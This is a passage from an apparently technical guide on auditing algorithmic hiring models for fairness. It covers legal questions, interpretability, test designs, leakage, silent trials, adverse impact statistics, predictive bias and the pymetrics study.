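The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that separate models for separate groups could be legal. Roughly, she distinguishes using race to decide how informative another fact is from giving someone points for their race. Her argument is strongest where predictors have different slopes across groups. Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree. In their view, two applicants with identical answers should not get different scores because of their group. Their reading is the safer one for an employer.

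The line they draw is less secure than the table suggests, because no American court had ruled on group-conscious design when they wrote. The penalised call-centre model does not take an applicant's group as an input, but it gives less credit for fast speech because most fast speakers are in group A. Arguments on both sides seem plausible. A rejected fast speaker might argue that the employer lowered the weight on speed because of race, and the employer could reply that the same rule applies to everyone and was chosen before anyone applied.

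The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, suggested in 2023 that developers adjust models to reduce adverse impact, but it removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact. Employers now have less official support for making such adjustments, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue them under the Civil Rights Act if the adverse impact remains.

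### Whether anyone can explain the model

An explanation of how a model scores people helps an auditor find proxies. Rottman and colleagues give the phrase "my husband" as a hypothetical example. If managers rate men lower, the phrase can gain a positive weight because it suggests that the speaker is a woman. An auditor who can read the weights will notice this and can ask what the phrase has to do with the job. An explanation also helps an employer who has to defend the model's relevance in court.

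A vendor can explain the whole model or one decision. To explain the model, it can list the most important predictors and describe the people who score high and low. To explain a decision, it can report which predictors moved the applicant's score most, or show a similar applicant who scored higher.

Campion rejects the common description of selection models as a "black box" because developers can examine many of them directly and get descriptions of what the rest score. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, accept that nobody can directly inspect the calculations inside a deep neural network, but argue that studying the data and the output can give a fairly precise understanding of it. This seems right for a model with meaningful predictors, but it is harder to accept for the interview model. Although that model is only a linear regression,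 each of its 768 language-model predictors is a number with no meaning of its own, so a list of their weights would explain little.

For such predictors, Hickman and colleagues suggest checking the input text. If the interview questions concern the job and the software has removed names from the transcripts, the scores are at least based on relevant material. An applicant can still say "my husband" in answer to a relevant question, so this check doesn't replace a search for proxies.

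They also ask that any complexity that makes a model harder to interpret be justified by better prediction. In the interview study, ridge regression reached a correlation of 0.547 with word predictors alone and 0.556 with the 768 language-model predictors added. A firm could reasonably forgo that gain to keep the model easier to interpret. Campion and Campion note that complex methods may improve little on ordinary regression in large samples, though they may help more when there are few people for each predictor. Keeping a model interpretable can still limit its performance by more than a negligible amount. Geden and Andrews, in *Fair and Interpretable Algorithmic Hiring Using Evolutionary Many Objective Optimization*, found that their hiring models could improve further without the constraints that let people analyse them.

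### When the employer trains nothing

An employer can now skip training by giving a ready-made language model an interview transcript and asking for a score from 1 to 5. The model's developer trained it on text the employer has never seen, for purposes other than predicting performance at this call centre. The employer cannot add a penalty to the loss function, and Hickman and colleagues describe retraining such models as prohibitively expensive. The questions about training then apply to what the employer does control, chiefly the prompt, the scoring rubric and the model version.

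The rubric largely determines how much each quality counts toward the score, as weights do in a regression. Suppose it gives three points for solving the customer's problem and two for fluent expression. The fluency criterion may lower the scores of people who speak English as a second language, and the firm should justify it as it would justify a predictor. If the prompt includes a few scored examples, they act as a very small training sample, so the firm should check who the people in the examples are and who did the scoring.

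Even without a loss function, the firm can compare prompts the way a developer compares models. It scores the same few hundred past interviews with each prompt, then calculates the scores' correlation with performance and the gap between groups (d). If one prompt gives a correlation of 0.40 and a d of 0.35, and another gives 0.39 and 0.15, the second is probably the better choice. If the firm tries dozens of prompts on the same interviews, some will do well by chance, so it needs to confirm the result on new interviews.

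The rule about group information becomes harder to apply because a résumé may reveal an applicant's sex, race or age to the model. Removing names and pronouns helps, but proxies for group membership remain. Hickman and colleagues cite early research which found that instructing the model to value diversity reduced bias. Such a prompt may be legally risky because the model could infer an applicant's group and raise the score on that basis, which would bring group information into the scoring of an individual. An instruction to ignore group membership avoids that problem, but the firm would have to test whether it works.

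A language model can also write a reason for each score, but the reason may not describe what produced the score. If the model writes that an applicant lost a point for a vague answer, the auditor can make the answer more specific, change nothing else and check whether the model restores the point. The auditor should record the exact prompt, rubric, settings and model version used in such tests. If the provider replaces the model, the employer is using a different selection model, even if the prompt is unchanged.

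## Who is in the test sample and when it was collected

A finished model needs a test on people who played no part in building it, and the checklist has two questions about them. Question 9 is whether they resemble the people whom the model will score. Question 10 is whether the testers collected their data after training. A vendor can truthfully say that it tested on "unseen data" when the answer to both is no. The call-centre firm could find unseen data in four places:

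| | Collected with the training data | Collected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 300 of the 1,000 agents, set aside at the start | Agents who record interviews next year |
| Applicants | Last year's applicants, if the firm kept their recordings | Next year's applicants |

Only a sample of next year's applicants tests a selection model on both new people and a later period. In medicine, *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a test on 630,000 visits to an urban hospital that had supplied no training data, but the visits came from the same years as the training data. Such a test can show that a model works for different patients, but not that it will still work next year.

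Personnel psychologists make a related distinction between concurrent and predictive studies. In a concurrent study, a firm tests incumbents and looks up their performance at about the same time. In a predictive study, it tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance months or years later. Concurrent studies are quicker, but incumbents have practised the job and have less reason than applicants to impress anyone. "Predictive" means that people were tested before their performance was measured, while "lagged" means that the sample was collected after the model was trained. If a firm trains a model in 2027 on interviews that applicants recorded in 2022, a test on other applicants from 2022 is predictive but not lagged.

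Hickman and colleagues warn that testing a model on current employees may misjudge group differences among applicants. Suppose that the model's scores and the recruiters' ratings both average 0.4 standard deviations higher for group A than for group B, and correlate 0.5 within each group. The recruiters set one standard for everyone and hire 34% of group A and 21% of group B. A vendor that tested the model on the people hired would report a gap of d = 0.28, rather than the 0.40 among applicants, because hires from group B had to be rated further above their group's average to meet the standard.

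Changing the mix of people in a test sample can also hide a gap between groups. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested eight ways of reducing bias in language models on both balanced samples and samples with the natural mix. On the natural mix, the average difference in selection rates was 138% larger, and two measures based on errors were 36% and 50% larger. A firm can still test extra people from a small group to get a more precise result for that group, but those people should be typical of the group's applicants, and the firm should weight any overall figure back to the real mix.

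### Four test designs

The usual designs differ in which errors they can reveal:

| Design | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single random split | Overfitting | Luck in who ended up in the test; any fault common to all the archived cases |
| k-fold cross-validation | Overfitting; variation between parts of the sample | Any fault common to all the archived cases |
| Split by date | Changes that had already happened within the archive | Changes since then |
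| Lagged sample | Changes since training; faults in the live data | Later changes; the effects of acting on the scores |

For a single random split, the firm shuffles its 1,000 agents, trains the model on 700 and tests it on the other 300. Hickman and colleagues call this the least rigorous design because chance affects the result so much. If the true correlation between scores and ratings is 0.30, a test on 300 people will usually show a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the test includes only 30 people, and the range widens to between about zero and 0.6.

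Measures of fairness are similarly unstable. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew samples of 1,000 from standard datasets, trained a model on each sample and found that the measures could vary widely between samples. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a comparison by Friedler and colleagues in which the results of bias-reduction methods depended on how the researchers split the data. A vendor that tries several splits can therefore choose one that makes its model look fairer, so an auditor should ask how many it tried.

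In k-fold cross-validation, the firm divides the agents into k equal parts, for example five parts of 200. It trains a model on four parts, scores the fifth, and repeats this until it has scored all five. Each agent's score therefore comes from a model trained without that agent's data. The firm can use all 100 members of the small group in the test, which narrows the range to between about 0.1 and 0.5. Strictly speaking, the firm has tested five models other than the one it will use, which it trains afterwards on all 1,000 agents.

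Neither design helps if every agent recorded the interview in the same quiet office. The training and test samples then contain only clear recordings, so the model has been neither trained nor tested on applicants who call from somewhere noisy, such as a kitchen.

To split the sample by date, the firm trains the model on agents hired before 2025 and tests it on those hired in 2025. Li and colleagues used this design in their study of exploratory hiring. In a rolling version, the tester trains on the first year and tests on the second, then trains on both and tests on the third, and so on. Testing on several years shows whether a good result depended on one unusual year.

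A random split usually makes a model look better than a split by date, but the difference varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared the two for models that predict clicks on adverts. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For one test date, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the split by date. For another, the difference was less than 0.001.

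One drawback of splitting by date is that it withholds the newest cases from training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that date splits generally produced weaker models than random splits. A developer can avoid much of this problem by using date splits to choose the model's settings and then retraining on all the data.

Hickman and colleagues consider a lagged sample the most rigorous design because it reflects how people will use the model. It is also the only one of the four designs in which the developers could not have seen the test data, since the data did not exist when the developers built the model.

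### Leakage

Leakage means training a model on information that would not be available when it scores a new person, such as information from the test sample or the test period. It often happens by accident during data preparation.

Suppose the call-centre firm has 5,000 word counts for each of its 1,000 agents, and none of the counts is related to performance. A developer finds the 20 counts that correlate most strongly with the ratings in the whole sample, then sets aside 300 agents as a test sample and combines the 20 counts into a score. Each chosen count correlates about 0.1 with the ratings by chance. This correlation appears in the test sample too, because the developer used all 1,000 agents to choose the counts. The combined score will therefore correlate about 0.4 with the ratings in the test sample, but about zero with the ratings of new agents.

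The correlation would be about 0.4 in both group A and group B, so this useless model would also seem equally accurate for both. To prevent this, the developer has to set aside the test sample before choosing predictors and, when using k-fold cross-validation, choose the predictors again within each training sample.

Leakage can take other forms:

- The same person is in both samples. An agent who recorded two interviews may have one in each, and the model can learn to recognise the speaker.
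- A predictor comes from after the decision. Personnel files may show how much coaching an agent received, which nobody knows about an applicant.
- Developers keep returning to the test sample, for instance to pick the best of 50 versions of the model.

Removing leakage can make a model look fair only because it fails equally for every group. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* describes a re-test, with precautions against leakage, of a model that predicted which young athletes were at high risk of injury. The model found none of the high-risk athletes in either sex or age group. The difference between the sexes was therefore zero in the share of high-risk athletes it found, and 0.0008 in how often it predicted high risk.

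### The German job-seeker study

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) tested models that an employment service might use to decide whom to help. On the day someone registered as unemployed, the models predicted whether that person would stay unemployed for more than a year. The data covered 643,690 periods of unemployment in Germany that began between 2010 and 2016. The researchers split the data by date, training the models on 20,000 periods from each year up to 2015 and auditing them on all 89,710 from 2016. No model used gender or nationality as a predictor.

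The researchers chose the models' settings with a rolling split that began by training on 2010 data and testing on 2011, and ended by training on 2010 to 2014 and testing on 2015. They then retrained the best version of each model on all six years and applied it to 2016.

They took two precautions that a hiring study also needs. They used only predictors known when the person registered, and they left out people who became unemployed in 2017, although their data ran to the end of that year. By then, the only people in that group with a known outcome were those who had already stopped being unemployed, so including them would have added only successes. A call centre that predicts who will stay for a year has the opposite problem with recent hires, because the only ones with a known outcome are those who have already left.

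One form of leakage remained, because someone who became unemployed in December 2015 could not count as long-term unemployed until December 2016. An employment office starting in January 2016 therefore could not have trained on complete data for 2015. The effect was probably small, since models trained on 2015 alone did almost as well as those trained on all six years. The call-centre firm's ratings arrive after a year, so to avoid this leakage, a split by date needs a one-year gap between the last agent in the training data and the first in the test data.

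The most accurate model was reasonably useful. Of the 10% of cases it rated riskiest in 2016, 37.4% became long-term unemployed, compared with 12.8% of all cases. The next table shows the percentage-point differences between groups in how often the model would have marked people for support.

| Who gets support | Training years | Women minus men | Non-Germans minus Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 2010–2015 | +3 | −6 |
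| Riskiest 10% | 2015 only | +2 | −7 |
| Riskiest 25% | 2010–2015 | +7 | −12 |
| Riskiest 25% | 2015 only | +6 | −8 |
| Middle 50% | 2010–2015 | −3 | +23 |
| Middle 50% | 2015 only | −4 | +22 |
| (Actually long-term unemployed) | | +1 | −2 |

Training the model only on recent data made little difference, though Kern and colleagues had expected that it might reduce the discrimination learned from the past. The rule for using the scores mattered far more. Non-Germans were much more likely than Germans to get support if it went to the middle half, and less likely if it went to the riskiest cases. When support went to the riskiest cases, the model exaggerated the real differences.

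The audit covers only one later year, so it can't show how stable these gaps are. *KAISEN* (2026) notes that most audit studies also evaluate a model at a single point in time. A tester needs held-out cases from both the training period and later periods to find out whether the gaps change over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) sets aside 30% of the cases in every period for this purpose.

### Whether fairness holds in another year or place

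Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict which patients would die, be readmitted or get pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models on held-out patients from 2013 and then on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, quarter by quarter.

The difference in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, but for readmission the racial gaps stayed fairly stable. The gap between men and women in how well predicted risks matched real rates nearly closed for death and pneumonia. An auditor who had tested the pneumonia model only in 2013 would have missed both the widening gap in accuracy and the narrowing gap in how well its predictions matched real rates.

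Testing a model in a new place can change its fairness results more than testing it on data collected a decade later. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 12,024 cases from two American states to identify skin conditions from photographs. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on held-out cases from the same source, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions, and the photographs differed too, so correcting for age alone would probably not have been enough.

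The group a model disadvantages can change even between units of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained another model on patients in general intensive-care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it in the heart units. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and better for them in the heart units. Comparing only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

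They also set out conditions under which a gap will carry over to a new population. A difference in selection rates will stay the same if, within each group, the predictors have the same distribution as before. A difference in error rates will stay the same if this also holds among people with the same outcome. The call-centre firm can check the condition for selection rates as soon as applicants record their interviews, because this check does not require performance ratings. If applicants from group B speak faster or use fewer customer-related words than incumbents from group B, the old figure for the gap may not apply.

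Methods for reducing bias may not work when a model is used in a different place from where it was trained. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models of income on data from California and applied them to 11 other states. Models corrected by two standard methods, one applied during training and one afterwards, exceeded the permitted gap in every state. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also trained on California data and found that three existing methods gave almost the same results as an uncorrected model in all eight test states. California was one of the eight, so these methods had little effect even in the state where the models were trained.

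When the test data was collected can have a similar effect. In one comparison in *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), which uses government data, a neural network's average error initially differed by about 13 between groups. Under a random split, four corrections reduced this gap to between 9 and 11. Under a split by date, none of them reduced it, and one raised it to 24. Results for other kinds of model were mixed, but a developer who used only a random split would have adopted a correction that failed on later data.

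Retraining on the new population may not close the gaps either. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, researchers used data from veterans to test and retrain an existing model of prolonged opioid use. Retraining made the model more accurate overall, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and some other groups.

### Running a silent trial

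In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on the scores. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list other names for it, including "shadow evaluation", and describe a major gap in local evidence of how medical AI performs and how equitable it is. The call-centre firm could run one on this timetable:

| Date | What the firm does |
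|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Freezes the model, including the speech-recognition version and the cut-off, and writes down the comparisons it will make |
| March to August 2027 | Scores every applicant, keeps the scores from recruiters and supervisors, and hires by its old method |
| September 2027 | Compares scores between groups and with the incumbents' scores, and looks for missing or strange values |
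| March to September 2028 | Has supervisors rate each new agent after a year in the job |
| October 2028 | Compares the ratings with the scores, overall and for each group |

Freezing the model matters because the trial has not tested any later version. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests also recording how often a model is used on people it was not built for. At the call centre, these might be applicants who use a speech aid.

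*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that used ultrasound images of children's kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing its predictions. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

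The team first suspected that the low AUC came from differences between the patients, since the new ones were younger than those in the original data and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the format of the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. Splitting the original data could not have revealed this, because all the original images were in the same format.

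The team had now used the trial data to repair the model, so those data could no longer provide an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. They reported that the model found over 90% of obstructed kidneys in each subgroup they checked. It found 100% of those in girls, but there were only six. A model that missed a fifth of such cases on average would still find all six about a quarter of the time.

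### Why the scores must stay hidden

If the firm starts hiring by the scores during the trial, it will have ratings only for people who scored well. This range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and ratings. If the firm hires the top fifth by score, a correlation of 0.30 among all applicants falls to about 0.15 among those hired, and the firm needs roughly four times as many people to detect it. Hiring by the old method also leaves most applicants without ratings, but it usually lets in some people with low scores.

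The scores can also change the outcome. A supervisor who knows that a new agent scored 4.6 may rate the agent more generously or assign easier calls, which helps make the prediction come true. In medicine, a correct warning may instead lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. *TRIAGE* therefore recommends hiding predictions from clinicians, so that a trial can detect changes in the patients or in the model's accuracy without influencing care.

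### What a trial costs and when less will do

The timetable takes 19 months, during which the firm pays for both the model and the old hiring method. Campion reports that machine-learning scores have predicted job performance about as well as ability tests do, with a correlation of about 0.20 before statistical corrections. The firm would need ratings for about 190 new agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. If a fifth of new agents leave within the year and the firm hires one applicant in five, it would need about 240 hires from about 1,200 applicants.

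Comparing groups takes many more people. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.30 in group A and 0.10 in group B, the firm needs about 360 rated agents from each group. If 40% of the people it hires are from group B, it needs more than 5,600 applicants. Few employers hire on that scale, but a vendor could combine trials from several deployers with similar jobs.

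A gap in scores is much easier to measure because every applicant has a score. With 300 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, the firm can estimate d to within about 0.18. It would have this estimate in September 2027, a year before the ratings are complete. It could also find crude faults within weeks. The kidney model, for instance, gave everyone the same answer, which a team can notice without waiting to see who needs surgery.

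The firm can also shorten the wait for outcomes by using an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters, which *AI as an intervention* suggests for silent trials. For new agents, this might be an exam at the end of training or the share of problems they solve on the first call in their third month. The firm should first check among its incumbents that the early measure predicts the annual rating equally well in each group; otherwise it introduces another biased outcome.

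A small firm could reasonably settle for a split by date and a silent trial of two or three months. This would reveal faults in the live data and large differences between applicants and incumbents. It would not show whether the scores predict performance equally well for each group of applicants, so the firm should not claim that they do. A vendor whose model will score hundreds of thousands of people has a stronger reason to run a full trial, because the cost per applicant is small and a mistake would affect many more people.

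## Group differences, adverse impact and prediction errors in the test results

Suppose the call-centre firm has a suitable test sample of 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Question 11 on the checklist is how much average scores and selection rates differ between the groups, which the firm can answer from the scores alone. Question 12 is whether the scores are about equally accurate for both groups, with no systematic over- or underprediction. To answer it, the firm also needs to know how people later performed.

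### Testing for adverse impact

At the cut-off the firm plans to use, 180 applicants from group A pass and 88 from group B:

Selection rate, group A = 180 / 600 = 30%

Selection rate, group B = 88 / 400 = 22%

Impact ratio = 22 / 30 = 0.73

The ratio is below 0.8, but chance could have produced some of the gap. To find out how much, the firm works out the selection rate for everyone together, and from that the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of this size:

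Overall rate = (180 + 88) / 1,000 = 0.268

Standard error = √(0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.0286

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.0286 = 2.8

The gap is 2.8 times the typical chance difference (z = 2.8), which is above the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the model really passed both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would turn up in about one in 200 samples.

The next table repeats the calculation with a tenth as many applicants and with a hundred times as many.

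| Applicants | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 18,000 of 60,000 (30%) | 11,600 of 40,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 3.4 |

With 100 applicants, the ratio is below 0.8 but means little, because it would have been 0.83 if one more person from group B had passed. With 100,000 applicants, the gap is almost certainly real but only one percentage point wide. An auditor therefore needs both the ratio, to measure the size of the gap, and z, to judge whether the gap could be due to chance.

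A model can treat groups differently and still produce a low z. If the true selection rates were 30% and 22%, a test on groups of 60 and 40 people would detect the difference only about one time in seven. A small employer should keep its records and test again when it has more applicants for the same job.

Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio of pass rates is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, while Hickman and colleagues count it when either condition is met. The stricter rule is better for reporting adverse impact, and the looser one is better for deciding what to investigate. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio can also hide a gap in rejection rates. If 98% of group A and 94% of group B pass, the ratio is 0.96, but the model rejects people from group B three times as often.

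### Comparing the gap with the outcome

Once the firm has performance ratings, it can check whether the model has widened the gap that was already there. Suppose that group A's ratings average 0.3 points higher than group B's, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The model recovers both averages exactly, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.6:

d for the ratings = 0.3 / 1 = 0.3

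d for the scores = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The model pulls individuals' scores towards their group's average but leaves the distance between the averages unchanged. The interview model described earlier did the same, and its gap between groups was wider than the one in its ratings.

If the firm could select on the ratings themselves and took the top 20% of group A, the same cut-off would admit 12.7% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.63. If it selects on the scores instead and again takes the top 20% of group A, it admits 9.0% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

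The effect is larger for weaker models. When ordinary regression is working as it should, the standard deviation of the scores is about r times that of the ratings, where r is the correlation between the two within each group. A model that recovers the group averages therefore has

d(score) = d(outcome) / r

This gives 0.5 when r is 0.6 and 1.0 when r is 0.3. A vendor with a poor model can truthfully say that its scores reproduce the averages in the employer's ratings, even though the model selects far fewer people from group B than selecting on those ratings would. Better predictors help because they restore some of the spread. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it changes the gap and the spread by the same factor.

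### Equal accuracy

Equal accuracy is the requirement that scores be about as accurate for one group as for another. Computer scientists usually define it from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the model decided and what turned out to be true. Take the same example, and call an agent good if their rating is above group A's average. The firm selects everyone whose predicted rating is above that average. If ratings and scores follow bell curves, then for every 1,000 applicants from each group:

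| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, good | 352 | 207 |
| Selected, not good | 148 | 102 |
| Rejected, good | 148 | 175 |
| Rejected, not good | 352 | 516 |

Several measures of accuracy come from these four rows:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Correct decisions / all applicants | 70% | 72% |
| True positive rate | Good applicants selected / all good applicants | 70% | 54% |
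| False positive rate | Other applicants selected / all other applicants | 30% | 17% |
| Precision | Good applicants selected / all selected | 70% | 67% |

The model's overall accuracy is slightly higher for group B, mainly because it correctly rejects more applicants from that group. But a good applicant from group B has a 54% chance of selection, compared with 70% for an equally good applicant from group A. The correlation between scores and ratings is 0.6 in both groups, so a vendor could report that the model is equally accurate for both. A claim of equal accuracy means little unless the vendor names the measure and the cut-off.

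The rows for applicants the model rejected are hard to fill in, because a firm learns how good they were only if it hired some of them by another method, as in a silent trial. Without those hires, it can calculate the model's precision but not its true positive rate.

### Predictive bias

Psychologists usually follow Anne Cleary's 1968 definition, under which a test is biased against a group if it makes consistent errors in predicting that group's outcomes. A model is unbiased by this definition when people with the same score later perform equally well, on average, whichever group they are from. The model in the example meets this condition. In both groups, applicants with a predicted rating 0.4 points above group A's average later perform 0.4 points above it, on average.

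The full test is the regression with separate intercepts and slopes, which came up in connection with the training sample. An auditor who has only summary figures can use an approximation:

difference left over = d(outcome) − r × d(score)

The reasoning is short. An applicant who scores one standard deviation higher can be expected to perform r standard deviations better. If group A's scores are higher by d(score), its performance should therefore be higher by r × d(score). Subtracting this from the real difference in performance leaves the part that the scores do not explain. With the figures in the example, nothing is left:

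0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0

Now suppose the developer uses a penalty to cut the gap in scores to 0.2, and that the correlation stays at 0.6:

0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18, or about 0.2

Among people with the same score, those from group A will now perform about 0.2 standard deviations better. The model overpredicts group B's performance relative to group A's. The sign matters, as the last two rows of this table show:

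| d(outcome) | r | d(score) | Left over | At the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Groups perform equally well |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Group A performs better |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | Group A performs better |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 | Group B performs better |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | Group B performs better |

A negative result is more worrying for group B because it means that the model underrates its members and the firm is turning away people who would have done better than some of those it hires. Faulty transcripts could cause this, for example, by lowering the scores of people whose work was as good as anyone's.

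The approximation assumes that the slope is the same in both groups and that all three figures describe the same people, so an auditor should not combine the gap among applicants with a correlation among hires. The approximation also needs a fair number of ratings. With 300 rated agents from group A and 200 from group B, the margin of error is about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.18. With 60 and 40 agents, it is about 0.32, and the result would probably be inconclusive. Biased ratings would distort the result.

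In the interview study by Rottman and colleagues, the unpenalised model leaves a gap in prediction errors between Black and White teachers of about 0.44 − 0.556 × 0.62 = 0.10. With a penalty weight of 10, which almost closed the gap in scores, the gap in prediction errors is about 0.44 − 0.488 × 0.07 = 0.41. These estimates are rough because the published correlations are for all teachers together. But if the ratings were fair, the penalty seems to have removed most of the gap in scores by adding a good deal of predictive bias.

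### Why the criteria conflict

No choice of cut-off or weights would have satisfied every criterion in the example. The reason is an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, during the debate about COMPAS. If p is the share of a group who are good performers, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

Suppose the share of good performers, p, is 0.50 in group A and 0.38 in group B, and a model has a precision and a true positive rate of 70% in both groups. Its false positive rate is then 30% in group A and about 19% in group B. When precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, the false positive rate can be equal only if the groups have the same share of good performers, the model selects no poor performers, or it selects no good performers. This follows from the definitions of the measures, so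 it holds for any model. A model with equal selection rates and equal precision would also have to find a larger share of the good performers in the group that has proportionally fewer of them, so its true positive rates would differ.

The people who choose between these criteria mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about who should bear the consequences of the model's mistakes.

Psychologists who build tests generally choose the absence of predictive bias as their fairness criterion, in line with their professional standards. This criterion is appealing because applicants with the same expected performance get the same treatment. It also fits how employers use scores, since they know an applicant's score before they know how the applicant will perform.

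Computer scientists who prefer equal true positive rates want applicants who would be good at the job to have the same chance of selection in every group. In the example, such applicants have a worse chance in group B, only because the group's average is lower and the model predicts individual performance imperfectly. To give them the same 70% chance as good applicants in group A, the firm would have to lower the cut-off for group B by 0.22 points. It would then select 449 of every 1,000 applicants from group B instead of 309, and the share of those selected who turn out to be good would fall from 67% to 60%. Hickman and colleagues treat separate cut-offs as disparate treatment, so an American employer could not safely do this.

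Supporters of equal selection rates often distrust the ratings used as the outcome variable or think employers should help to undo unequal opportunity. They have a strong case if the ratings are unreliable, since precision and predictive bias are both defined in terms of them. But if the ratings are sound, equal selection rates require the firm to pass over people it has good reason to expect will do better.

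For hiring, predictive bias seems the best main test when an employer has trustworthy ratings, with true positive rates reported beside it to show how often good applicants are rejected. A more accurate model reduces the conflict. If r rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example, the gap in scores would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 with no predictive bias.

### Four million applications to pymetrics

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from calculations, experiments or single employers, but Bommasani and colleagues studied the models of one vendor, pymetrics, in use across many employers. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. A model for each position turned the results into a score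 between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and those applicants had little chance of reaching a recruiter.

The company tried to remove bias from each model before release. Its researchers had pooled all applications and reported no group differences large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also pooled the applications and got the same result. They then tested each position separately, because the American guidelines concern selection for a particular job.

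| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The figures in the last column are corrected for the number of tests. If each test has a one-in-forty chance of flagging a fair position, 772 tests of fair positions will produce about 19 false alarms. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are expected to be false alarms. The corrected figure is the right one for judging the vendor. It is less reassuring for an employer with one flagged position, since a regulator might investigate that position alone.

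The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that had enough data, or about 82 positions. These popular positions drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320, from a smaller share of positions but many more applications.

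Results varied by occupation. After correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of the 48 computing and mathematical positions tested and in 3.1% of the 64 sales positions. Even pooling positions within a single occupation hid most of this adverse impact. It remained visible in architecture and engineering, where the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.65, though only eight positions had enough data.

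### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can do more than blur a difference. Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs at the call centre:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 for group B |
| Basic enquiries | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.72 for group A |

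Technical support shows clear adverse impact against group B, with a z of 2.8. In the pooled figures, however, group A seems to be at a disadvantage, because most of its members applied for the harder job. Pooling can also create a gap when there is none within any job.

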